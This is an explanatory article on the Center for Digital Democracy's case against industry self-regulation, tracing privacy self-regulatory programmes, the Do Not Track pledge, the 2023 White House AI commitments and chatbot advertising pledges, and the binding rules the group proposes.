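# Jeff Chester and the Center for Digital Democracy on AI industry self-regulation

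## Why do Jeff Chester and the Center for Digital Democracy say that privacy self-regulation failed?

Jeff Chester is the executive director of the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), an advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that has campaigned on online privacy and digital advertising since 2001. Before that, he and the media scholar Kathryn Montgomery ran the Center for Media Education. They started it in 1991, and it spent much of the decade pressing Congress and regulators to limit marketing to children. Montgomery has since worked with CDD on its research. Katharina Kopp, the deputy director and director for policy, wrote the group's 2026 report on how companies use AI to advertise to young people. The Rose Foundation for Communities and the Environment pays for part of that AI work, according to CDD's *Newsroom*.

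Much of CDD's work is reading what companies tell advertisers and passing it on to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. In a September 2026 comment to the FTC, Chester quoted the discount chain Dollar General on its "100 million reachable shoppers" and the grocer Kroger's data subsidiary on the 62 million households whose data it processes. CDD also files complaints and organises joint letters. In October 2025 it published a letter from 36 organisations asking the FTC to suspend Meta's plan to personalise advertising with people's chatbot conversations. The text is in CDD's *Publishings*.

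The Center for Digital Democracy (CDD) objects to self-regulation mostly because of incentives. A company that earns its money from personal data has little reason to write a rule that cuts off its supply of that data, and Chester expects a committee of such companies to do no better. But CDD is a party to this dispute, so its account of the history needs to be checked against other people's records.

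### How a promise becomes enforceable

Self-regulation here means rules of conduct that an industry writes, applies and polices itself, without being legally required to have them. A binding rule is a duty that a statute, regulation or legal order imposes and a public authority or court can enforce.

In the United States, self-regulation and law overlap because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. No general federal law governs how companies treat the data they collect online. But a company that publishes a privacy policy and then breaks it may have deceived its customers, and the FTC can act on that. *Privacy Online* (2000), the FTC's testimony to the Senate, describes an early case against Liberty Financial, whose "Young Investors" website allegedly told children falsely that their survey answers would stay anonymous. The case ended in a consent order,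 a settlement that puts legally enforceable duties on the company.

A company can be fined for breaking a consent order, but usually not for a first deception under Section 5. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million after the FTC alleged that it had violated a 2011 order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking cookies.

So a voluntary promise can acquire some legal force, but not much. The FTC can hold a company only to what the company told people, and the company can word its promise loosely, withdraw it, or decline to make one.

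### The industry bodies of 1997 to 2007

*Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) is the fullest account of the early programmes. Gellman and Dixon wrote it for the World Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group that Dixon directs. They used public documents, including archived copies of the programmes' own websites, and covered the efforts they judged to be leading, five of which were industry bodies.

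| Body | Began | Members | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group (companies selling data that identify or locate people) | 1997 | 14 companies | Closed in 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | Over 60 companies and associations | No substantive activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnline Privacy Program (Better Business Bureaus) | 1998 | 244 companies by 2000 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
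| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | 12 companies, down to 2 by 2002 | Revived around 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | IBM, Ford, AT&T and others | Handed its work to other groups in 2002 |

Gellman and Dixon count a programme's disappearance as a failure in itself. They also looked at how much of its industry each programme covered, who wrote its rules, whether anyone checked compliance and whether members could leave. By their account, the typical self-regulatory body was based in Washington, wrote its rules in private without consumer representatives, signed up a fraction of its industry and let members quit at any time.

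The timing of the industry's self-regulation makes the study useful to Chester's case. Advertising networks set up the Network Advertising Initiative when the FTC began to take an interest in behavioural advertising, which means choosing ads from a record of what a person does online. Membership dwindled as the FTC's interest faded, then recovered when the agency returned to the subject in 2007 and 2008. Members offered an opt-out cookie, a small file in the browser marking the user as someone not to target. People who cleared their cookies also deleted their opt-out, and newer tracking methods bypassed the opt-out. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that the audits the rules required ever took place.

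That pattern fits the idea that companies regulate themselves only under threat, but does not quite prove it. The dot-com crash reduced the number of online advertising companies in the same years, which could explain part of the drop from twelve members to two.

One of the study's charges also looks too strong. The Individual Reference Services Group said it closed because of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 financial privacy law. Gellman and Dixon call this deceptive because, they say, the law did not cover the group's members. But the three big credit bureaus belonged to the group, and in 2001 a federal court upheld the FTC's decision to apply its rules under that law to credit bureaus, so the explanation was at least partly true. Gellman and Dixon have a stronger case about the group's yearly compliance reviews, whose reports the group did not post on its website.

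Programmes with government involvement did not do obviously better. Under the Safe Harbor Framework of 2000, US companies certified to the Commerce Department that they met European privacy standards. Three studies found that many did not, and the department did little about it. Another effort, P3P, was a technical standard that let browsers read a site's privacy policy automatically. In 2010, Carnegie Mellon researchers checked over 33,000 sites that used P3P's short-form policies and found errors on 11,176, including 134 that carried a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe.

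The FTC's own surveys are less partisan, and their results are more mixed. In 1998, 14 percent of a sample of 674 US commercial sites gave some notice of what they did with personal data. By early 2000, 88 percent of a random sample of 335 sites posted at least one privacy disclosure, though no law required most sites to do so.

The agency then checked the disclosures against four standard principles: notice of what a site collects, choice about further uses, access to one's own data, and security. Of the sites in the random sample that collected identifying data, 20 percent at least partly met all four. Among the busiest sites, 42 percent did. Only about 8 percent of the random sample displayed a privacy seal, the industry's main way of enforcing its own rules. These figures are based on what sites told visitors, so the sites' actual conduct could have been better or worse.

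The FTC voted three to two in May 2000 to ask Congress for a general online privacy law. Commissioner Orson Swindle, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, called the FTC's report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected that the majority was abandoning an approach it had accepted until then. Samuel Levine (2023), in *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*, recounts that the FTC dropped the request less than eighteen months later, under a new chairman, and cited the progress of self-regulation. The agency asked Congress again in 2012, but Congress has still not passed a general privacy law.

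### The do-not-track pledge

The best-documented test of an industry promise began that same year. "Do not track" was a browser setting that, when switched on, sent websites a signal that the user declined tracking. The signal blocked nothing by itself and relied on the companies that received it, so somebody had to decide what honouring it would involve. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, had a working group on the question from 2011. The W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* list of former participants includes Chester as an invited expert.

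On 23 February 2012 the Obama administration presented a "privacy bill of rights" and a commitment from the advertising industry. According to the White House's *We Can't Wait*, companies delivering nearly 90 percent of behavioural advertisements, including Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft and AOL, had agreed to comply when consumers chose to control tracking. The FTC would be able to enforce the commitment. The trade publication Next TV's *Industry Commits to Enforceable Browser-Based Do Not Track* explained that a company that made the pledge and broke it would have engaged in an unfair and deceptive practice under Section 5.

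The industry's own wording was narrower than the White House's. The pledge came from the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade groups that ran an opt-out programme with a small icon on targeted ads. Felten (2012), in *Re: White House event*, compared the two texts for the working group. In the White House version, companies would use the W3C's do-not-track technology. The alliance had promised to add browser signals to the ways people could express preferences under its own principles. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher in the group, read this as the existing programme plus two conditions: browsers could not switch the signal on by default, and they had to tell users that it did not stop all data collection.

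Chester (2012) answered Mayer on the group's mailing list the same night. He feared that companies would first talk users out of exercising their choice and mislead them about profiling. In its public statement, *White House Privacy Bill of Rights*, the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD) said it would negotiate in good faith but would have preferred legislation. It predicted that companies under the alliance's scheme would stop showing targeted ads but keep building profiles, and that the scheme could derail the W3C's work. CDD urged the government not to let the setting be "hijacked by the data collection industry".

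eWeek's *White House Releases Online Privacy Bill of Rights* reported that the alliance's general counsel, Stu Ingis, expected a one-click button within about nine months. The next day Zaneis (2012), counsel of one of the alliance's member associations, told the working group that the industry had not agreed to such a button. In May, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default, and the alliance objected, as The Download's *DAA Raises Concern About Default "Do Not Track" Browser Setting* (2012) recorded. The objection had some logic, since a default is not obviously a user's choice, but it also protected the industry from a signal that millions of people would have sent.

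In July 2013 the working group rejected the alliance's proposal for the standard. The proposal would have limited how long companies could keep the exact addresses of pages a person visited, but would have let them continue recording presumed interests such as travel, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). The alliance quit the group two months later.

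The alliance's managing director, Mastria (2013), blamed the W3C. After two years the group had not agreed on a definition of tracking or on the harm it was trying to prevent, and Mastria thought its co-chair, the law professor Peter Swire, had thrown out the normal procedure. Swire replied that the group had spent more time on the alliance's text than on any other proposal, and that he and his co-chair had explained their decision in about forty pages. CDD published both letters with its own comment, *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3*, which called the complaint about definitions disingenuous because the companies knew how their own tracking worked.

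Chester's February 2012 forecast holds up well against these events, but blame is harder to assign than CDD suggests. Mayer, a critic of the industry, had resigned from the group before the alliance did, and he too complained that it had no clear rules for making decisions. Swire no longer saw any workable standard that both advertisers and privacy advocates would actively support.

The alliance asked the W3C to drop the project in 2014, as Associations Now (2014) reported. By 2018 all the major browsers offered the setting, according to the W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), so users could send the signal, but companies did not widely adopt their side of the system. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, and *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* records that too few had put the specification into use to justify making it a standard. Section 5 was little help, because the alliance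 had promised to add a signal to its own programme on its own conditions, and a company that never told its users it honoured the signal had told them nothing false.

### Weak enforcement, or the wrong tool?

Advertisers dispute that their programmes failed. According to Mastria's letter, by 2013 the alliance's icon accompanied more than a trillion ad impressions a month, with an explanation and an opt-out one click away, and the programme had spread to 30 countries. The commerce secretary and the FTC's chairman were among those who commended the programme on the day of the pledge, according to the Association of National Advertisers' release *White House, DOC AND FTC Commend DAA'S Self-Regulatory Program* (2012).

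These are achievements of a kind, and the icon reached far more people than any of the bodies of 1998. But the trillion impressions only count how many times the icon was displayed. Mastria gave no figures for how many people opted out or how much less data companies collected as a result, which would be better measures of the program's success.

A better defence of self-regulation is that the programmes were sound in principle but badly enforced. Gellman and Dixon allow for this. They do not argue against improved self-regulation, and they suggest letting consumers choose their own representatives, having members commit for a term of years, and setting benchmarks for success.

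BBBOnline does not fit that view well. It was the strictest of the early programmes: it checked its members independently, required them to take part in dispute resolution and published complaint statistics. Few companies joined. Gellman and Dixon suspect that the strictness put them off, although they could not establish why the programme ended. If they are right, programmes largely need weak enforcement to keep their members, because a company that dislikes a strict programme can join a lax one or none at all. In *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*, Rubinstein lists poor incentives for companies to take part among the critics' arguments. More FTC money would not fix that problem, but a legal duty on the whole industry would, because companies could no longer escape the rules by leaving a programme.

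### The children's law as the alternative

The United States did create such a duty for websites that collect data from children. The FTC reported to Congress on this data collection in June 1998, and four months later Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The law requires sites directed at children under 13, and sites that knowingly collect their data, to get a parent's consent. In 2000 these were the only websites under mandatory federal privacy rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*.

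CDD told the FTC in 2026 that "we are also largely responsible" for the act. CDD did not exist in 1998, so the claim can only refer to Chester and Montgomery's earlier group, the Center for Media Education. That group did campaign for such a law, and in 1996 it published an investigation of online marketing to children and complained to the FTC about KidsCom, a children's website. But "largely" is an advocate's description, since the FTC's survey and its formal recommendation to Congress also helped bring about the act.

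COPPA allows self-regulation through "safe harbor" programmes run by industry groups, but the FTC has to approve each programme, and members must meet the same standards as everyone else. Gellman and Dixon note that few companies have joined. They suggest this is because the main attraction of self-regulation had been avoiding a law, and here the law already applied.

The YouTube case shows how a binding rule lets regulators penalize a company and require changes. In April 2018, CDD, along with the group now called Fairplay and some twenty others, complained to the FTC that YouTube was collecting data from children without their parents' consent. YouTube said its service was for people aged 13 and over, but the FTC and New York's attorney general alleged that it had advertised its popularity with children to toy companies. In September 2019, Google agreed to pay $170 million, then a record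 under COPPA, and to have channel owners identify videos made for children. Two of the five FTC commissioners dissented because they found the terms too weak.

The main difference from Do Not Track is that nobody had to show that YouTube had broken a promise. But by the time the groups complained, the law had been in force for eighteen years and YouTube had been running for thirteen.

The act also has gaps. It protects children only until they turn 13, a limit that a bill known as COPPA 2.0 would change. For general-audience services, the duties depend on what the company knows about a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. In March 2026, Kopp objected to an FTC policy statement on age verification, arguing that platforms such as Meta and Google can already tell which users are children and would rather avoid the obligations that come with admitting it. CDD, Fairplay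 and the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the policy let general-audience services collect personal information from every user, including children, to work out who was a child, without asking parents first.

### From privacy to AI

Levine, like Chester, applied this history to AI in a September 2023 speech, two months after several AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House. He directed the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection at the time but was speaking for himself, not the commission. He called the decision to rely on self-regulation for online privacy a grave mistake, and said one self-regulatory failure seemed to be "begetting another". Companies had gathered personal data for years without real limits, he argued, and some were now building AI systems on it and rewriting their privacy policies to collect more.

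An FTC official's agreement gives Chester's view some support, but less than it seems to. Levine says self-regulation sped up under the threat of a law and collapsed afterwards, but his footnote cites a legal scholar's book that relies on Gellman and Dixon, so it adds no new evidence. He also cites an eighteenfold rise between 2017 and 2021 in reported losses to fraud that began on social media. Fraud was illegal throughout, so that rise is more relevant to enforcement than to the lack of a privacy law. His survey figures, such as the eight in ten American adults who feel they have little or no control over how companies use their data, show that people are unhappy with the result, but not that a statute passed in 2000 would have made them happier.

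MediaPost's *Privacy Self-Regulation Not Working, FTC Consumer Protection Head Says* quoted comments on possible FTC privacy rules in which the Association of National Advertisers argued that the agency should not presume that data-based advertising is harmful without a record to support it.

Levine considered self-regulation a success at the National Advertising Division, the industry body he was addressing, which judges whether advertisements are truthful. It has a clear aim and is independent of the companies it judges. It is also backed by the FTC and a settled body of law on false advertising, and he considered this backing the most important condition for its success. Companies regularly help it, because one that loses sales to a rival's false claim has good reason to report it. He found no such policing among AI developers, which were all expanding their data collection. There was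 also no agreement yet on what rules for AI should achieve.

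## What did AI companies promise the White House in 2023, and how much is such a promise worth?

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments about AI. These were public promises with no written penalty for breaking them. Eight more companies signed a slightly different version that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

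### The eight promises

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published by the White House, lists the companies' promises in about three pages. Before major releases, staff and outside experts would try to make a new model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, and look for risks such as help with weapons or hacking. The companies would work toward sharing information about dangers with each other and with governments. They would guard the weights of unreleased models, the numbers learned in training that a thief could use to run a copy. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. They would also prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy, and help apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

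Promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2, so these promises did not cover the chatbots people were using that summer. It is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day a model is released. If it means the day of release, a company could launch a very popular model slightly weaker than the best one on the market without having to report on it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version instead compared models with the signing company's own most advanced model.

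The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. They accepted no penalty for breaking them and no deadline for reporting progress, and the White House assigned no one to check compliance. It did call the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

### Almost nothing about customers' data

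The word "privacy" appears three times in the document. The White House's introduction lists stronger privacy protections among the things companies owe the public, and the companies promise to prioritise research on protecting privacy and "commit generally" to advancing it. None of them promised to collect less data about customers, delete it sooner or keep it out of advertising, which the document does not mention.

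For CDD, that leaves out the main problem. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertising, a plan CDD had asked the FTC to suspend. Meta had signed the 2023 commitments, but the plan does not appear to have broken any of them. The 2012 do-not-track pledge at least dealt with a specific practice, and the White House announced that the FTC could enforce it. Neither the 2023 text nor the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mentions the FTC.

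Neither Jeff Chester nor CDD seems to have commented publicly on the commitments that summer, but people with similar views did. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which later helped lead the campaign against Meta's plan, said in July 2023 that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". Linda Griffin was in charge of public policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Her *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023) compared the companies' assurances with those made when the internet and social media were new. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a Senate hearing on AI rules that July, called many of the commitments non-enforceable and relatively unspecific, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023).

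### Pledges about ads in chatbots

CDD's own criticism is about later promises that do deal with advertising. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, Kopp (2026) examined what nine companies say about ads and their AI products, paying particular attention to children and teenagers.

OpenAI began showing ads in the free version of ChatGPT in February 2026. A month earlier, it had promised that "during our test" it would not show ads in accounts where the user says they are under 18 or OpenAI predicts that they are. Kopp objects that the pledge covers only a test, and OpenAI decides when the test ends. OpenAI also uses its own model to estimate ages from behaviour, so a teenager who uses ChatGPT much like a young adult may see ads anyway. No outsider has audited the model or knows how often it misclassifies such teenagers as adults.

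The test has also started to look like an ordinary advertising business. By Kopp's account, OpenAI opened a self-service system for advertisers in April, and by June it was letting them pay by the click or by the action a user takes afterwards. According to Kopp's appendix, OpenAI personalises ads in the United States unless users switch this off, while in the European Union and the United Kingdom its policy is to ask for consent first. Stricter data protection law is the obvious explanation, although OpenAI may have had other reasons.

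Meta says that it does not use AI chats to personalise ads for users it knows to be under 18, and that it targets their ads only by age and location. The Center for Digital Democracy replies in *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026) that this depends entirely on Meta correctly identifying minors. A 15-year-old who signed up with a false birth date gets the same targeted advertising as an adult. The objection is fair, but COPPA, which is binding rather than voluntary, has much the same weakness.

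Microsoft keeps personalised ads away from children's accounts in its Copilot assistant, but other ads can still appear there.

Anthropic is the only one of the nine that has promised to stay free of ads altogether. It announced in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Kopp, who discloses having used Claude to help research and draft the report, points out that Anthropic qualified the promise by saying it would be transparent if it needed to "revisit this approach". Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the promise costs it less than it would cost Meta. On Chester's view of incentives, that makes the promise more believable for now, but less so if Anthropic came to need advertising money.

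In all these cases, CDD objects that the company writes the promise, can end it when it likes, and checks its own compliance. This would be true even if every company kept its word, so it is a reason for distrust but not evidence that anyone has broken a pledge.

Kopp also argues that companies make such promises mostly when threatened. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, stopped open-ended chats for minors after lawsuits involving teenagers' suicides. Meta added parental controls after reporters revealed internal policies that had allowed its chatbots to have sexual conversations with minors. OpenAI published proposals for teenage safety while it faced lawsuits and a possible ballot measure in California. The order of events fits Kopp's argument, but these were also young products whose makers were still learning how teenagers used them. If pressure does produce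 the promises, the courts and the press deserve some of the credit for any good the promises do.

### The case for voluntary promises

Supporters of the 2023 commitments mostly cited speed. In ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks* (2023), Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that governments and companies can create and refine voluntary terms much faster than new laws.

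Voluntary commitments can indeed be made quickly. The heads of four AI companies met the president and vice president in May 2023, and the seven companies had signed by late July. Congress can also act quickly, as it did with COPPA, but it still has not passed the general privacy law that the FTC requested in 2000.

Refining the commitments has gone less well. For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) added that companies have different responsibilities depending on their part in developing AI. But the promises stayed essentially the same, and Apple accepted them in 2024. As Wang and colleagues point out, keeping them the same meant asking companies that largely do not build models to guard model weights.

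Some supporters hoped the promises would keep stricter laws away. Pete Erickson, who runs a company that organises technology events, told Fox Business that the industry should be taking such steps "to avoid draconian legislation". Kopp accuses the industry of this motive. But Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

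A better argument for the promises is that they may be enforceable. OpenAI published the list on its own website, in *Moving AI governance forward*, so it is a public statement by the company, and Section 5 could apply to it as it does to a privacy policy. If a company says that independent experts test its major models and then skips the tests, the FTC might be able to act without a new law. According to Tech Brew (2023), the linguist Emily Bender and the policy researcher Brandie Nonnecke didn't expect much from the commitments themselves, but both pointed to the FTC as an effective regulator while there was no federal AI law.

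Section 5's reach depends on how a promise is worded. The companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had run, and anyone can check whether those reports exist. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "work toward" sharing information or to advance privacy. The FTC would also have to show that the broken promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, and probably few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer guards model weights.

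The pledges about ads fit Section 5 better because a promise to show no ads to users under 18 is specific, and a parent might well rely on it. But the FTC could enforce it only while the company kept making it. If OpenAI openly declared its test over, or Anthropic openly announced a change of mind, it would be hard to call either company deceptive.

### How well the companies kept the 2023 promises

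Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on the commitments' wording, and answered them for all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The team blames much of the disagreement on the promises' ambiguous wording.

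OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83 percent). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13 percent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every listed kind of risk |
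| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Guarding model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that made no such content passed automatically |
| Publishing reports on models | 64% | All 16 companies described what their models could do |
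| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Applying AI to major problems | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |

Wang and colleagues give two different average scores for the weights. They differ because the data company Palantir gets full marks in the detailed scores, but the text lists it among the companies that scored zero.

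A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only the promise about reports obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Secrecy is a much worse excuse for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because such rewards work only if people know about them. All eight companies that scored zero on rewards had signed in September 2023 or later. Salesforce, one of the eight, said it had kept this promise, but it had not specified that its reward programme covered its AI systems.

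Some of the scores are probably too generous. Anthropic got 4 of its 24 points for marking audio and images, which it does not produce. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

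The privacy scores show how little the vaguest promises require. Ten companies passed, including Meta and OpenAI. Amazon passed by publishing research on subjects such as generating text privately, while Anthropic failed because the researchers found no relevant evidence. A year later Meta was using people's chats to personalise ads, and soon afterwards Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude. The researchers had to score the promises as worded, and they question whether commitments this general mean anything.

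It is also hard to tell how much the commitments changed what the companies did, because nobody knows what they would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies' practices already fitted the promises better than those of later signatories. Every company met the requirement to describe what its models can do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since these descriptions also help sell the models. Far fewer published evidence that they had kept the costlier promises. Chester's argument about incentives would predict roughly this pattern, but a study of published documents cannot show whether a company was unwilling to keep a promise or kept it without publishing evidence.

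Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments be worded precisely and suited to each company's role, with regular public reports on what each company has done. They do not conclude that governments should give up on such commitments. They single out a page on Anthropic's website that lists the company's commitments alongside its actions, though they do not treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept them.

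### Where things stood in late 2026

The federal government still used voluntary arrangements in 2026, but backed them with more force. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

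A company that has watched this happen may not feel free to refuse, so the framework will provide little evidence of how companies behave when left to themselves. The 2023 commitments were public, but as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026), so outsiders cannot compare promises with conduct.

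In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (October 2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC was relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

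The FTC's inquiry could test the Section 5 argument with evidence that Wang and colleagues did not have, because the agency can demand documents that the companies have not published. But a subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and the inquiry may have little to do with the 2023 promises.

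## What binding rules does the Center want, and what speaks against them?

CDD wants rules that apply whether or not a company has promised anything. It has asked the FTC to enforce existing law, Congress to pass a general privacy law and a stronger version of COPPA, and the states to limit what AI systems may do to young people.

### Demands on the FTC

The *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (October 2025), published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), relies first on a 2020 consent order. That order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of every new or modified practice that uses consumers' data, and to document its safeguards. The letter's 36 signatories argue that personalising ads with people's chats is plainly such a practice. This gives the FTC a good reason to ask for Meta's assessment, but the order does not forbid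 the practice, so Meta could write a thorough assessment, add safeguards and go ahead.

The letter also makes two arguments under Section 5. The first is that the practice is deceptive, because people expect chats with an assistant to stay out of advertising and Meta had offered AI features for two years before it disclosed this use. The second is that the practice is unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The injuries the signatories cite are lost privacy, discrimination and fear of speaking freely.

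Neither argument is certain to succeed. Meta announced the change eleven weeks ahead and emailed its users, so it would be hard to argue that it deceived them about later chats. People can also avoid the practice by not talking to the assistant, although Meta gave those who do use it no way to opt out.

The signatories asked the FTC to do five things:

- say publicly whether it had reviewed Meta's risk assessments, and release its findings
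- open a Section 5 investigation
- make Meta suspend the plan in the meantime
- finish a 2023 proposal, since put on hold, to stop Meta from making money from minors' data
- issue guidance that companies need adults' opt-in consent to use chat data, and may not use minors' chat data commercially at all

The FTC did not stop the plan, and Meta went ahead in December 2025.

In September 2026, Chester commented on personalised pricing, where a seller uses data about a shopper to decide what price or discount to offer (Center for Digital Democracy, *CDD Tells Trump FTC to Regulate Commercial Surveillance Pricing*, 2026). The FTC had proposed a policy statement that, by Chester's account, treats disclosure as a remedy. Chester says decades of research show disclosure doesn't work. He wants the agency to withdraw the statement and bring Section 5 cases against the data collection itself.

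Some evidence supports this view of disclosure. Kopp cites studies in which labels did little to protect teenagers who felt attached to the influencer promoting a product. But a price notice differs from an ad label because a shopper who learns that a store charges other people less may be able to shop elsewhere.

Chester's evidence is also stronger on data collection than on prices. For example, he quotes Kroger on using coupons to "win back households", but a coupon lowers the price for the household that gets it. To show harm, the FTC would need evidence that personalisation makes some people pay more than they otherwise would.

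### Two laws from Congress

CDD still wants a general privacy law, which Congress has never passed, but Kopp thinks such a law would not be enough. A 2024 draft, the American Privacy Rights Act, would have let companies collect only the data they reasonably needed. But it was more lenient about data that platforms gather from their own users, which would have suited Meta and Google.

Kopp worries more about cohort-level inference, which means predicting a person's response from the behaviour of similar people, with little or no stored record about that person. A law about stored records may not cover it.

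COPPA 2.0 would extend privacy protection to teenagers and limit the use of young people's data for advertising. The Senate has passed it, and the Center for Digital Democracy urged the House to do the same. In June 2026 the House instead passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It combines twelve bills, and a late compromise added privacy protections for minors, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Senator Blumenthal had already called the revised version "dead in the Senate", as MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported.

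In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some of them about AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee* that one was the Kids Online Safety Act. Both chambers say they want to protect children online, but they have been advancing different bills.

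### Four principles for the states

Kopp addressed the 2026 report to California, but wrote its four principles so that Congress and other states could adopt them too. Suppose a company runs a free chatbot with ads, and many teenagers use it for homework and for advice about their skin. Under Kopp's principles, its duties would look roughly like this:

| Principle | What the company would have to do or stop doing |
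|---|---|
| Make commercial influence visible | Disclose what the system is built to maximise, such as clicks or purchases, including the part that chooses ads. Label a paid skincare suggestion so that a teenager would recognise it. |
| Ban the most harmful capabilities | Show minors no personalised ads, and ideally no ads at all. Stop inferring that a teenager feels insecure in order to sell her something. Stop measuring which approach worked on her and using the result to improve the next one. |
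| Judge systems by their effects | Check whom the system reaches, before and after launch. If it reaches minors disproportionately, show that it took adequate steps to prevent the banned practices, whatever the company knew about anyone's age. |
| Put the duty on the company | Keep outside profiles out of minors' chats, and minors' chats out of ad targeting, even if a parent consents. Disclose commercial deals that influence the model's training, and submit to independent audits. |

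A few states already have parts of this. Maryland bans targeted advertising to minors, and Washington bars chatbots from simulating distress when a minor tries to leave. But Kopp found that none of the more than one hundred AI laws states had adopted by early 2026 was aimed specifically at AI-driven advertising. California's rules on automated decisions expressly exclude advertising from their strongest protections.

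The first principle seems to clash with Chester's view that disclosure doesn't work. Kopp answers that this disclosure is mainly for regulators and researchers, who can act on it, and that it is only a minimum. They might still learn little from it. A company could truthfully report that its system maximises "relevance", and regulators would need the audits to find out what that meant.

### Free speech

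The ban on advertising is the easiest proposal to challenge in court, because US courts protect truthful advertising as speech. Kopp concedes this and cites *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's rules against advertising tobacco near schools because they also kept truthful messages from adults. Kopp therefore treats a ban on personalised ads to children as the part on firm legal ground, and a ban on all ads to children as the goal.

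Even that core may be open to legal challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A ban on personalised ads would likewise single out marketing as a use of data. A court could well decide differently, because protecting children is a stronger reason for such a rule than protecting doctors, but Kopp's ban would probably have to overcome this precedent.

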